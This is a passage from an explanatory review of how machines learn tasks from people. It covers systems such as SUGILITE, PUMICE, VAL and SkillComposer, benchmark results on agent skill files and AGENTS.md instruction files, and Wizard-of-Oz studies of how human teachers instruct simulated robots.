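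SUGILITE stores the demonstration as a script of actions on items in the app, and generalises it by comparing the spoken command with the text of those items. If the user says "order a cup of iced cappuccino" and then taps a menu item with the same name, SUGILITE infers that the drink can vary. It then looks for other items in the same position in the menu's structure and saves them as alternatives, so one demonstration is enough to order other drinks from the menu.

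The comparison doesn't help when the command contains no matching words. A user who taps a steakhouse in a list of restaurants may want the cheapest steakhouse, the place with the most reviews, or the one with a promotion. Replaying a tap on that restaurant would be wrong as soon as the list changed.

SUGILITE therefore asks the user to explain the choice. It represents the screen as a graph of items and relations, such as which price belongs to which restaurant and which items are next to each other. It then turns the explanation into a search of this graph. It highlights in red the item the user tapped, and in yellow any other items that fit the explanation. The user keeps refining the explanation until only the intended item fits. Li and colleagues report that the 45 people in a preparatory study could give useful explanations.

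### PUMICE: asking about each unknown part

PUMICE, which extends SUGILITE, starts with conversation and uses demonstrations to fill gaps. *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations* (Li, Radensky and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this approach with the command "If it's hot, order a cup of Iced Cappuccino", given to an agent with no prior knowledge of weather or coffee.

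PUMICE recognises the "if", so it treats "it's hot" as a true-or-false condition and the rest as an action. It marks both parts as unknown and asks how to tell whether it's hot. The user answers that it's hot when the temperature is above 85 degrees Fahrenheit. PUMICE can parse the comparison but has no definition of "temperature", so it asks how to find that value. The user opens a weather app, PUMICE highlights the numbers on the screen that could be temperatures, and the user points to the current reading. PUMICE then asks how to order the drink, and the user demonstrates in the Starbucks app.

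In recursive clarification, the agent asks how to do each part of a task it doesn't know, then asks about any unknown parts of the answer, until it knows how to do every part. This lets people begin with a rough description and add detail only where the agent needs it. When an instruction says what to do if the weather is hot, PUMICE also asks what to do if it isn't, because people often leave this out. If the user wants a hot latte in that case, they don't need to give a second demonstration, because PUMICE can already order other drinks.

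PUMICE stores three kinds of knowledge: procedures, conditions such as "hot", and ways of looking up a value such as the temperature. Keeping them separate makes them easier to reuse. A later task can use the same definition of "hot", keep the weather reading but change the threshold, or apply the comparison to something else. When the user says "if the oven is hot, start the cook timer", PUMICE asks whether "hot" means the same as it did for coffee. The user says no, sets a threshold of 400 degrees, and shows where to read the oven's temperature.

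Seeing an app also makes people's instructions more precise. In a preparatory study with 58 people, 33% of those who saw no app used unclear ideas such as "daytime", compared with 9% of those who saw a screenshot with the relevant information.

Ten people later taught PUMICE four tasks each, including setting an alarm if traffic was heavy and ordering pizza if the food budget allowed it. All of them succeeded, taking about 19 to 25 minutes for all four tasks, and those with little programming experience were almost as fast as the programmers. But Li and colleagues had asked them to keep trying until each task worked and advised them to explain things through information available in apps. Their success therefore shows that people could recover from misunderstandings, but not that misunderstandings were rare. One participant doubted that teaching was worthwhile for a task he could do "with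 5 taps". PUMICE also couldn't combine conditions, as in "when the weather is cold and raining".

### VAL's algorithm

The assistants described so far used conventional parsers, which struggled with phrasings their developers had not anticipated. PUMICE, for example, misread the word "it" in "it takes longer than 30 minutes to get to work". *VAL* (Lawley and MacLellan, 2024) kept recursive clarification but used GPT models to process language.

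VAL stores what it learns as a hierarchical task network, a tree in which a task breaks down into subtasks and finally into primitive actions. An ordinary program controls the lesson and calls the language model for one small job at a time:

1. **Segment.** The model splits the user's message into single steps in the order the agent should do them. It replaces pronouns with the things they refer to and writes out repetitions, so "twice" becomes two steps.
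2. **Map.** For each step, the model picks a known action that means the same thing, or reports that there is none.
3. **Fill in the arguments.** If there is a match, the model chooses the objects the action applies to from a list of things in the environment.
4. **Check by paraphrase.** The model turns the chosen action and objects back into a sentence. A separate call decides whether this sentence means the same as the user's original step. If it does, VAL adds the action to the procedure.
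5. **Ask.** If there is no match, or the paraphrase is wrong, VAL treats the step as a new action. The model gives it a name, and VAL asks the user how to do it. The answer goes back through the algorithm from the beginning, which may lead to more questions.
6. **Generalise and store.** Once VAL has interpreted the whole answer, the model decides which of the objects in it can change next time. VAL saves the name, these variables and the steps as a new known action.

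The paraphrase check is there because the mapping step sometimes chose an action that was only related to the request. For "get an onion", it might choose "move to the onion". The check rejects that match because the two phrases don't mean the same thing, and VAL asks the user instead.

Lawley and MacLellan divided the work this way because GPT models of the time were unreliable when they handled the whole task. In a cooking game, the models made up plausible but impossible steps, such as washing a knife when the game had no washing action. VAL can only execute actions from its list. Once it has selected a stored task and filled in the objects, it can carry out the steps without calling the language model.

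An earlier version used the model only to parse messages and match actions. Lawley and MacLellan (2023) showed in *Interactive Learning of Hierarchical Tasks From Dialog With GPT* that the model could recognise "pull your hand back" and "bring it back to the original position" as the same action. But one of them had typed the entire lesson, so the demonstration is little evidence of how well the system would work with other people.

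### Cooking an onion, then a tomato

In the cooking game Overcooked-AI, VAL starts with two primitive actions, moving to an object and pressing the space bar. The lesson begins with the command "Cook an onion". Neither action matches this command, so VAL creates a new action called "cook" and prompts the user to explain how to do it.

The user answers, "First, get an onion. Then, put it in the pot and turn it on." VAL splits this into three steps: get an onion, put the onion in the pot, and turn the pot on. It has to identify the first "it" as the onion and the second as the pot. Getting an onion is also unfamiliar, so VAL asks about that before going on. The user says to go to the onion and hit space. VAL can match both steps to its primitives, so it has now learned "get".

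Lawley and MacLellan's published excerpt stops here. If the user explains the other two steps using the game's controls, the full tree looks like this:

```
cook(onion)
├── get(onion)
│   ├── moveTo(onion)
│   └── pressSpace()
├── put(onion, pot)
│   ├── moveTo(pot)
│   └── pressSpace()
└── turnOn(pot)
    └── pressSpace()
```

VAL then selects which objects can change. The food can change, but this kitchen always uses the pot, so VAL should replace "onion" with a variable throughout the tree and leave "pot" fixed. The subtasks also need variables so that "get" works for any object.

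If the user now says "Cook a tomato", VAL matches the sentence to "cook" and fills the variable with the tomato. Without needing to ask a question, it then works down the tree to the primitive actions: move to the tomato, press space, move to the pot, and press space twice.

Lawley and MacLellan say VAL should be able to handle the tomato, but their user study did not test this. Success depends on the generalisation step, which sometimes left an important object fixed. If it left the onion fixed, VAL would fetch an onion when asked for a tomato. Unlike Instructo-Soar, VAL also learned no conditions for its actions, so nothing in its tree requires the cook's hands to be empty before "get" begins.

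### VAL's user study

In a study published in 2024, twelve people tried to teach VAL to make and deliver onion soup in a game. Nine completed every milestone, two got as far as cooking the soup, and one completed none. Software crashes stopped two of the other three. Ten participants used the undo button, which rewound both the game and VAL's knowledge, and the median participant used it six times.

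During the study, users confirmed or corrected the model's decisions in place of the paraphrase check. They approved 93% of the segmentations, 88% of the object choices and 81% of the generalisations. They also approved 82% of the matches between steps and actions with GPT-3.5, and 97% with GPT-4. Lawley and MacLellan calculated that the paraphrase check would have rejected 99% of the wrong matches, but also 21% of the right ones. With the check instead of users, VAL would therefore rarely have accepted a wrong action, but it would have asked about some steps that matched actions it already had.

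This is encouraging for a system built on models that are several generations old, but it doesn't show that ordinary people could teach it. The researchers recruited participants through university communities, and all of them had at least "a lot" of programming experience. They had also practised the game and completed a tutorial on teaching VAL.

Even so, some users were unsure what VAL could understand. When two of them began with "I want to teach you to", VAL looked for an action called "teach". Many users found the constant confirmations tedious. VAL's questions were still much easier to answer than Rosie's, which included a request for the "verb and parameter arguments" of an action.

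### SkillComposer: routines from repeated requests

VAL learns a new action when the user explains one, whereas SkillComposer (Woods and Seifi, 2026) looks for actions worth saving in the programs it has already written. SkillComposer works with a simulated care robot that can move objects and feed a person, and it starts with five primitive functions, such as moving to an object and grasping it.

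The user types a request, and a language model writes a program for the robot. A second model judges whether the program would do what the user asked, and ordinary software checks that every function and argument is valid. If either finds a problem, the first model revises the program, up to five times. SkillComposer runs accepted programs and adds them to a collection. An algorithm called Stitch then searches the collection for recurring sequences of actions. Where the objects or positions in a sequence differ, it replaces them with variables, and another language model names and describes the resulting routine. The next program can call the routine, for example "place object on plate", as a single step.

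Woods and Seifi tested the components separately on 40 requests. Most of the improvement in success came from the second model's feedback, and the routines barely helped without it. On multi-step requests involving the care recipient, such as feeding the person a peach and then a banana, success rose from 2% with a single model to 98% with feedback. Adding the routines as well raised success to 100% and cut the average program from about ten function calls to between five and six.

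The routines may even have hurt performance. On requests about spatial relations, such as moving a banana to the left of a can, success was 76% with feedback alone and 40% with feedback and routines. The results varied widely, so the difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't fit well with Woods and Seifi's description of the two versions as comparable. Another weakness is that SkillComposer accepts a program before running it, so a mistake that the second model misses can enter the collection and perhaps become part of a routine.

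Twelve people with little or no programming or robotics experience compared the full system with the single model. When they rearranged objects on a table, 92% succeeded with SkillComposer and 50% with the single model, and they needed about two requests with SkillComposer instead of six. They were equally successful at preparing a meal with both. Feeding the care recipient often required quick, small corrections, so it went slightly better with the single model. Eleven of the twelve preferred SkillComposer, although the differences in their usability ratings were not statistically significant. Because the study tested only the complete system against the single model, it can't show how much the learned routines helped. Given the component tests, the feedback probably mattered more than the routines.

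### Learning a workflow from a recording

Computer-use agents, which operate a desktop or browser through the same screen as a person, have brought back teaching by demonstration. These agents already know how to use common software but lack local knowledge. *Work2Skill* (2026) gives the example of the request "submit my reimbursement", which doesn't tell the agent where in the company's systems to file the claim, what receipts it needs or how to check it first. An employee who does the task once on screen shows all of this, at least for one claim.

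*Instruction Agent* (2025) uses an expert's demonstration to guide an agent through tasks that other agents had failed, without further training the model. Each demonstration is for one task, but users can often adapt it to a similar one with minor edits. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) turns recordings of ordinary computer use into plain-language descriptions, which the agent then matches to whatever is on the screen. This is meant to keep the procedure working when the layout changes or an unexpected dialog box appears. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) is designed to repeat a demonstrated workflow reliably under restricted conditions, rather than to handle arbitrary desktop tasks. It runs checks along the way and records what went wrong.

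In *UI-Mate* (2026), a recorder on the user's Mac saves video and raw input, groups related events into actions, and keeps an image from the moment of each action and another from just after it. A model uses each pair of images to describe what the user did and what changed. It then groups the steps into named subtasks, like items on a checklist, and the user can correct the result. UI-Mate stores these corrections separately so that the model can't overwrite them.

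To have the task done later, the user chooses the workflow from a personal library. The agent still decides what to do on the live screen, but it has access to its progress through the workflow and the recorded steps for the current subtask. After reporting that subtask complete, it moves on to the next one.

PLOW had users talk during demonstrations because Allen and colleagues thought it was impossible to tell reliably from one silent demonstration which values were examples and which were constants. The language models in these newer systems can often make a sensible guess, because they have learned that dates and amounts change from one expense claim to the next. But a single recording doesn't show whether the user picked a particular cost code because of company policy or because of that day's trip. UI-Mate's editing step lets the user settle such questions, if they notice them.

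*Work2Skill* has the agent write the reusable version. It records the names and roles of the buttons and fields that the person used, along with linked video of what happened around them. The agent then replaces details specific to the demonstration with descriptions that depend on the new task, but keeps the rules, the order of dependent steps and the checks for completion. Results from earlier studies of desktop demonstrations are hard to compare because the studies used different recordings, tasks and test procedures, so *Work2Skill* also provides a shared collection of 350 human demonstrations, covering 64 tasks from one existing benchmark and 286 from another.

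## How well do language-model agents learn a task from written instructions?

*Work2Skill* has an agent turn a recording of someone's work into a written procedure, but people can also write the procedure themselves. For language-model agents, the usual format is a skill, a folder of written instructions that the agent loads when a task requires it. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. According to *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), it has since become an open standard that other companies' agents also support. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public skills, up from 37,000 in January 2026, though their count includes copies that appear in more than one collection.

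### How a skill works

At the start of a session, the harness shows the model only the name and short description of each available skill. If a description seems to fit the request, the agent reads the full instructions in the skill's file and follows them with its ordinary tools. It opens extra documents or runs scripts only when the instructions point to them. This keeps the context from filling up with instructions for unrelated tasks.

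Here is an invented skill for the expense report discussed at the start. Its folder also contains a list of cost codes and a short script.

```
---
name: expense-report
description: Turn receipts into a claim on the finance portal. Use when
  someone wants to be paid back for travel or client costs.
---

1. Read every receipt. Note the date, supplier, currency and total.
2. Convert foreign amounts at the rate for the date on the receipt.
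3. Pick a cost code from references/cost-codes.md. If two fit, ask.
4. Fill in the claim form and attach each receipt to its own line.
5. Run scripts/check_totals.py and fix any line it flags.
6. Save the claim as a draft. Do not submit it.

For a single receipt under £20, use the short form and skip step 5.
```

The skill's description matters because the agent has to match a request to the skill from that description alone. For example, someone might type "can you get my train fares back?" without mentioning receipts or a form, and the agent still has to recognize that the skill applies.

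Once the agent opens the file, its text becomes part of the model's input, so this is in-context learning. An agent with a skill interprets the procedure again each time it does the task, whereas VAL stores procedures as trees. The agent can therefore handle a receipt in an unfamiliar layout, but it is not guaranteed to carry out step 5.

### What skills add

SkillsBench tests an agent on the same task with and without a skill folder. It has 87 tasks from 8 fields, and most would take a specialist more than an hour. The task instructions never mention a skill, so the agent has to find it. Each skill must cover a class of problems, and reviewers rejected skills that contained answers or file names from the task itself. Automated tests determine whether the agent has passed.

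Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task in each condition. Skills written or selected by experts raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, but by very different amounts.

| Harness and model | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
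| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 |
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

The other models were GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, Grok 4.3, and MiniMax M3 and M2.7. Stronger models have appeared since, so today's agents would probably achieve higher pass rates, and the gain from skills may have changed too.

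How much an agent gains from written skills depends on its harness as well as its model. Skills raised Claude Opus 4.7's score by 18 points in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, but by only 11 in OpenHands, an open-source one. The weakest model gained least, which suggests that an agent needs some competence before instructions help. Good skills can still make up for a weaker model. MiniMax M2.7 with skills (34.9%) slightly outperformed GLM 5.1 without them.

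Natural science tasks improved most, from 42.0% to 70.8%. Software engineering gained 11.6 points, and mathematics and operations research gained 9.7. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to models being trained on far more ordinary programming than specialist laboratory or security work.

One of the largest gains came on a task about finding river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents improvised thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard distribution and gave the function calls to fit it, they passed 68.5% of the time. The agents could already do the calculation, but they didn't know that a hydrologist would choose it.

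The benchmark's design favours skills. Its reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they picked skills from the top quarter for quality. On the researchers' own 12-point scale, the benchmark's skills averaged 10.1, compared with 6.2 for public skills. The 16.6-point gain therefore applies to good skills on tasks that need them, and someone who downloads a skill at random should expect less.

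### Short skills, and failures after reading

Longer documentation didn't help more. Li and colleagues grouped the tasks by the total length of their skill files.

| Length of skill files | Gain (points) | With skills | Without skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 19.0 | 56.6% | 37.6% | 22 |
| Second quarter | 21.5 | 41.2% | 19.8% | 22 |
| Longer half, except the five longest | 14.5 | 53.8% | 39.3% | 38 |
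| The five longest | 0.7 | 40.0% | 39.3% | 5 |

The number of skills shows a similar pattern. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10. Li and colleagues therefore recommend focused skills, which is plausible because irrelevant text takes up context and may conflict with the useful part. However, the groups contain different tasks. Nobody shortened a long skill and retested it on the same task, and the group with the longest skills has only five tasks.

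An agent can fail because it never opens the skill or because it opens it and still gets the task wrong. The published counts imply that agents opened a skill in about 73% of the runs where one was available and failed about 45% of those runs. Codex with GPT-5.5 opened a skill in 99% of its runs and still failed a third of them. Li and colleagues conclude that finding the skill is usually not the main obstacle.

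That is true of Codex but not of every agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands opened a skill in only 54% of its runs. It passed 69% of those runs and about 34% of the rest. The 34% is almost the same as its score with no skills.

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did slightly worse with skills. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four runs out of 54, so some of the drops may be due to chance. Li and colleagues read the records of such runs and found skills that prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would do, replaced an approach the agent was better at, or required software the agent couldn't debug. They advise skill authors to state when a skill doesn't apply and to include a simpler fallback, as the last line of the expense skill does.

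### Skills that agents write for themselves

Writing a good skill takes an expert's time, so Li and colleagues also had agents write their own. In one session, an agent studied the task and, without solving it, wrote a skill. A fresh session then attempted the task with only that skill.

All three agents tested did worse than with no skill. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 lost 8.1 points, Codex with GPT-5.5 lost 11.3, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 11.5. The same agents had gained between 18 and 25 points from the expert skills.

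Li and colleagues audited a small set of runs with unusually large gaps and found several causes. In ten of twelve records from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill. In Claude Code, the two sessions shared one run, so the agent could use up the run writing the skill before it produced an answer. In one case, the agent made a correct output file in the first session but left it in a temporary folder because it had been instructed not to solve the task.

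When agents did use the skills they had written, they followed the mistakes in them. One skill listed a 3D scan's units as millimetres, and the agent reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert skill included a warning against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the example is less clear-cut. The best result for a self-written skill came from a leak. In the first session, the agent had seen the files it would work on in the second, and the skill it wrote listed the faults to fix.

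The audit explains why these skills failed to raise scores, but it doesn't explain the drop in scores as well. If an agent never opens a skill, its score should stay at the baseline, not fall 11 points below it. Missing runs and faulty tests may account for some of the drop, but much of it is unexplained.

Zhong and colleagues found instead that model-written skills did help on SkillLearnBench. They adapted 17 of its 20 tasks from SkillsBench, and kept only tasks that an agent usually failed without a skill and could solve with a human-written one. They also made several versions of each task, so that a skill had to work on more than the example its author had seen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was always the agent attempting the tasks, and it passed 10% without skills and 74.5% with human-written ones.

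When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the skills, the results depended on how it went about it.

| How Haiku 4.5 wrote the skill | Share of skills the agent used | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| In one attempt | 58% | 30.3% |
| By trying the skill and revising it alone | 51% | 26.5% |
| By trying the skill and asking a teacher after failures | 49% | 34.0% |
| With Anthropic's skill-writing procedure | 83% | 16.7% |

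The best result across all models and methods closed about 45% of the performance gap between an agent with no skill and one with a human-written skill. Stronger models didn't reliably write better skills. The agent used the skills from Anthropic's procedure most often, but they helped it least, so frequent use doesn't show that a skill is good.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement with SkillsBench. A bad skill can't do much to lower the score of an agent that passes only 10% of tasks. The three agents in the SkillsBench experiment started with pass rates between 36% and 47%, so a bad skill could make them fail tasks they would otherwise have solved.

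SkillLearnBench also shows the value of a teacher. In the third method, a model that could read the human-written skill acted as the teacher, answering questions and giving hints without ever revealing the text. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated revision led to real improvement when the feedback came from outside the agent, while agents that relied on their own feedback drifted away from a good solution.

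### Writing for a particular student

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Teaching the Harness*, tested whether a language model writes better skills when it adjusts them to the learner, as a human teacher would. Their teacher model watches a student model attempt some tasks and forms hypotheses about why it fails. It then probes the student with tasks that differ in one respect, such as the number of items in an inventory.

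In one experiment, the student (Qwen3-8B) had to restock every item that was running low, and its harness limited how many actions it could take. It succeeded with two items and failed with five or more. The teacher concluded that the student was running out of actions because it looked up each item separately, and wrote a skill that began by fetching all the stock levels at once. The student then passed 92% of inventory tasks, compared with 8% without skills. A second teacher, which saw failed attempts but didn't probe, wrote a sensible procedure that checked the items one by one, and the student passed none of the tasks.

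In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 taught DeepSeek-V4-Flash to handle files, inventories, arithmetic, programming and multi-step workflows. The student passed 75.0% of the tasks without teaching, 81.0% with skills the teacher produced without probing, and 86.5% with skills it produced with probing. Probing helped most where the action limit mattered, but it didn't help with arithmetic.

The skills were partly specific to the agent they were written for. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 93.3% of tasks with its own skill library and 83.3% with one written for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Gemini, which was already close to the maximum, the difference was 3.3 points. This is a problem for public skill collections, whose authors can't know which agent will use their instructions.

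Both teachers could add a skill to the library only if it raised the student's score on one to four practice tasks. When Liu and Wu gave the teacher a false description of the student, it wrote 48 skills and none passed this test. The library therefore didn't help the student, but the test also limited the harm that bad skills could do.

The evidence for probing itself is weaker than the evidence for the test. Probing's average advantage of 5.4 points comes from four runs with one pair of models, and in one of those runs the advantage was less than a point. In a small side experiment, skills that the student wrote for itself added 9.7 points, and replacing them with skills from Claude Sonnet 5 produced one more success in 72 runs. The self-written skills in SkillsBench may have failed more because nobody tried them out before use than because agents wrote them.

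The benefit of teaching also depended on the student's ability to use it. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest student, passed 11.7% of tasks whatever its teacher did. Qwen3-8B never opened a skill in 120 runs where opening them was optional, but gained 15 points when the harness supplied the relevant ones. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved when it selected its own skills but lost 14 points when it received the entire library.

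### Instruction files in code repositories

Software projects often keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent's harness loads it at the start of every session, whatever the task. These files typically describe how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public repositories have one.

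*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written an instruction file for agents. Each agent was tested with and without the file. The file raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, which could easily be chance. Files that the agents generated themselves lowered it by about 2 points, which could also be chance, and increased the cost of a task by about 23%. The pattern was similar on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an established benchmark of bug fixes, where generated files increased cost by 20%.

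The agents followed the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which partly explains the extra cost. An overview of the repository didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner, although agent developers recommend including one.

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest writing down only what the agent couldn't learn from the repository, such as unusual conventions. They measured success by whether the code passed its tests, which would miss some of what these files are for. For example, a maintainer may reject a change that breaks a naming or style rule even if it passes every test.

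*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) is a smaller study of newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53% of its runs without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 59% without and 57% with. The study had only 17 tasks, and it would have missed even a true improvement of 30 points almost half the time. Khatri also read the near misses and found programming errors and poor design choices, not a lack of knowledge that a file could have supplied.

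In one of Khatri's repositories, the instruction file contained a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code then ran the full set less often and finished in about a quarter less time, though this result comes from only five tasks.

These results are consistent with SkillsBench if instructions help more when they tell agents something new. The flood skill gave agents a method they didn't choose on their own, whereas a description of a project's folders mostly repeats what agents can see for themselves.

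### Learning rules that appear only in the prompt

When a model follows written instructions, it is usually hard to tell how much it learned from the text and how much it already knew. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write material that models could not have learned in training. The experts invented some of it, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered some existing facts, and took the rest from very recent or obscure sources. The benchmark has 500 of these documents and 1,899 tasks. In one example, the model reads the manual for a drone delivery system and must turn an operator's requests into valid commands. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

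With the documents, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks in February 2026. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The models did worst when they had to work out a law from data, solving 11.8% of those tasks on average. Dou and colleagues found that many errors came from ignoring or misusing what the documents said.

Strict scoring makes these figures look worse. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria, and there are about 17 per task. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. A low score can therefore come from answers that are mostly right, though such answers may not be good enough for someone who wants an agent to follow a procedure.

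*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of about 17,500 requirements in the evaluation criteria to the task or its document, usually to an explicit statement. It also compared twelve methods for helping models use such material and found that they improved little on putting the whole document in the prompt.

The best published score is 28.1%, according to *Ask Before You Answer* (October 2026). GPT-5.1 achieved it with a method that has the model list the requirements for an answer, then check its answer against the list and correct it. GPT-5.1 is now several releases old, so the score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

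### Does this count as interactive task learning?

Lawley and MacLellan, who built VAL, hold that prompting customises a system without teaching it anything. A skill is a folder of instructions that doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting the folder returns the agent to its original state. SkillsBench relies on this to get its baseline, which is the agent's performance without the skill.

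*SoK*, a survey by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes skills from prompt templates. They define a skill as *S* = (*C*, *π*, *T*, *R*), where *C* is the condition under which the skill applies, *π* is the procedure, *T* determines when it has finished, and *R* is the name and interface through which an agent calls it. In the expense skill, these correspond roughly to the description, the numbered steps, the saved draft and the name. In their account, a prompt template is only text that someone inserts, whereas a skill outlasts the session, serves later tasks, and can be revised or retired when it stops working. They compare skills to procedural memory, the part of Soar that holds its rules.

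Where the knowledge is stored doesn't determine whether an agent has learned a task. VAL would also lose the ability to cook an onion if someone deleted its stored procedures, and it didn't change its language model's weights either. If the agent is the model plus its harness and files, adding a skill changes what the agent can do from then on.

A better objection is that the author of an expert skill has already decided which conditions matter and which objects can change, so the agent only has to apply those decisions. Rosie learned these things for itself from a few steps about one blue cylinder. Using an expert skill also requires no conversation, so most of the SkillsBench results fall outside ITL as Wray and colleagues define it.

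The teacher condition in SkillLearnBench is much closer to interactive task learning. The agent attempts a task, asks about its failure, rewrites its instructions and keeps them for later tasks. The teacher is a model, which Shah and colleagues had allowed for. Whether an agent with a skill file has learned a task interactively therefore depends on how the file was written. Agents are still much better at using a good skill file than at producing one.

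## What do people do when they teach a machine?

An expert who writes a skill can plan it, reread it and cut what isn't needed. People who teach in conversation have to improvise, and most have never explained a task to a machine. They also adapt to whatever the machine can do, so a study of a real system partly measures that system's limits. To avoid this, researchers often run a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a person acts as the machine, usually without the teacher knowing.

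### Five intentions

In *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021) asked ten people to teach a simulated robot to build two kinds of wall from coloured blocks. The participants knew that a researcher was playing the robot. They taught over a video call, by talking and by moving the blocks with a mouse.

The researcher followed a script modelled on existing ITL systems. The "robot" learned a colour, shape or spatial relation from one example and reported that it had. If an instruction contained one unknown term, the robot named it, as in "I don't know right of". If there were several, the robot replied only that it didn't understand.

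The participants gave 493 instructions, and Ramaraj and colleagues identified five intentions behind them.

| Intention | What the teacher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Introduces a concept with an example, a definition or both | "All these objects are cylinders." |
| Expand | Adds examples, distinctions or counterexamples to an earlier lesson | "This is not a blue wall." |
| Evaluate | Asks a yes-or-no question, or asks for a description or a performance | "Is this a wall?" |
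| Correct | Supplies a concept that the learner lacks or has wrong | "The green cone is left of the green cube" |
| Revise | Rephrases or withdraws an instruction | "Cancel that." |

An agent that stored every sentence as a fact or a step would mishandle several of these. "Cancel that" is especially hard to handle because the agent has to work out how much of the last exchange to discard.

People combined the five intentions in very different ways. One lesson took 46 turns and another 223. A doctoral student in English literature with no programming background began with examples of colours, shapes and finished walls, tested the robot on them, and only then taught it to build. A participant with a computer engineering degree began by building a wall and narrating each step, and explained concepts as they came up. Recursive clarification suits the engineer's style. VAL could have used little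 of the literature student's opening lesson, because it learns only actions.

The study is better evidence of the range of things teachers do than of how often they do each one. The researchers asked people to use simple sentences and wait for a reply, and they recruited partly through a research company's mailing lists.

### Telling, showing and judging in one lesson

Interfaces for teaching machines often accept one kind of input, such as demonstrations or rewards. *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student* (Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues, 2011) examines how people teach when they can use several. In the first pilot, six people each taught a character in a simulated world to build a wall that blocks a line of sight. They typed their instructions freely and believed that the character was a program, although another participant controlled it.

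The teachers mixed different kinds of instruction. While stepping through the procedure, they would define a type of block, add a rule about which blocks go first, and praise the last move. Sometimes they performed an action and told the student to watch. PLOW requires teachers to announce where a procedure begins and ends, but these teachers generally didn't. They also called the same object a "block", a "box" and a "cube" without explaining that the words were interchangeable.

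In a second pilot, five people taught a small wheeled robot to find "treasure" hidden among blocks. Two of them had a robot that could not reply, and they resorted to something like programming, walking the robot through the task and only occasionally mentioning when a step applied. The other three had a robot with a few stock phrases, such as "Yes" and "I didn't understand", and they asked more questions and ran small tests. In both conditions, people gave more complex instructions when the robot succeeded and simpler ones when it made mistakes. The sample is tiny, but an earlier study of a program called Mable also found that teachers switched to a programming style once they noticed the program's limits.

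Kaochar and colleagues built an interface with separate tools for demonstrating procedures, labelling objects and giving feedback with happy or frowning faces. Twelve people used it to teach a simulated drone to find cargo boats and measure their radiation. They spread demonstrations and labels evenly over the lesson, but gave 62.5% of their feedback in the last third and 7.5% in the first. This fits the researchers' view that people use feedback to fine-tune behaviour they have already taught in other ways.

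Later studies found similar variety. In *Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* (2011), Kaochar and colleagues had 44 people teach a simulated robot and reported that their teaching styles differed considerably. *Spontaneous Interactions with a Virtually Embodied Intelligent Assistant in Minecraft* (2017) describes nine ways in which 18 school-aged players tried to interact with an agent and teach it, four through the game's controls and five by typing.

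### Rewards that point forward

People also use a limited channel for purposes its designers didn't intend. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people tried to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. They could only send rewards between -1 and 1 by dragging a mouse, and click on an object to show that a reward was about that object. Sophie really was a learning program, and 17 of the 18 players succeeded.

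The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many players used them as directions. This was clearest when Sophie faced a shelf holding an empty bowl or baking tray. Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded the empty object. There was nothing about it to praise, so they were presumably telling Sophie to use it next. Sophie's algorithm ignored which object the player had clicked and treated the reward as a judgement on what had already happened, so a hint about the next step could reinforce an unrelated action.

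On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive, and most players gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or that they gave up on negative rewards because she didn't react to them immediately. Many players also tried rewarding particular objects, but stopped once they suspected, correctly, that this made no difference.

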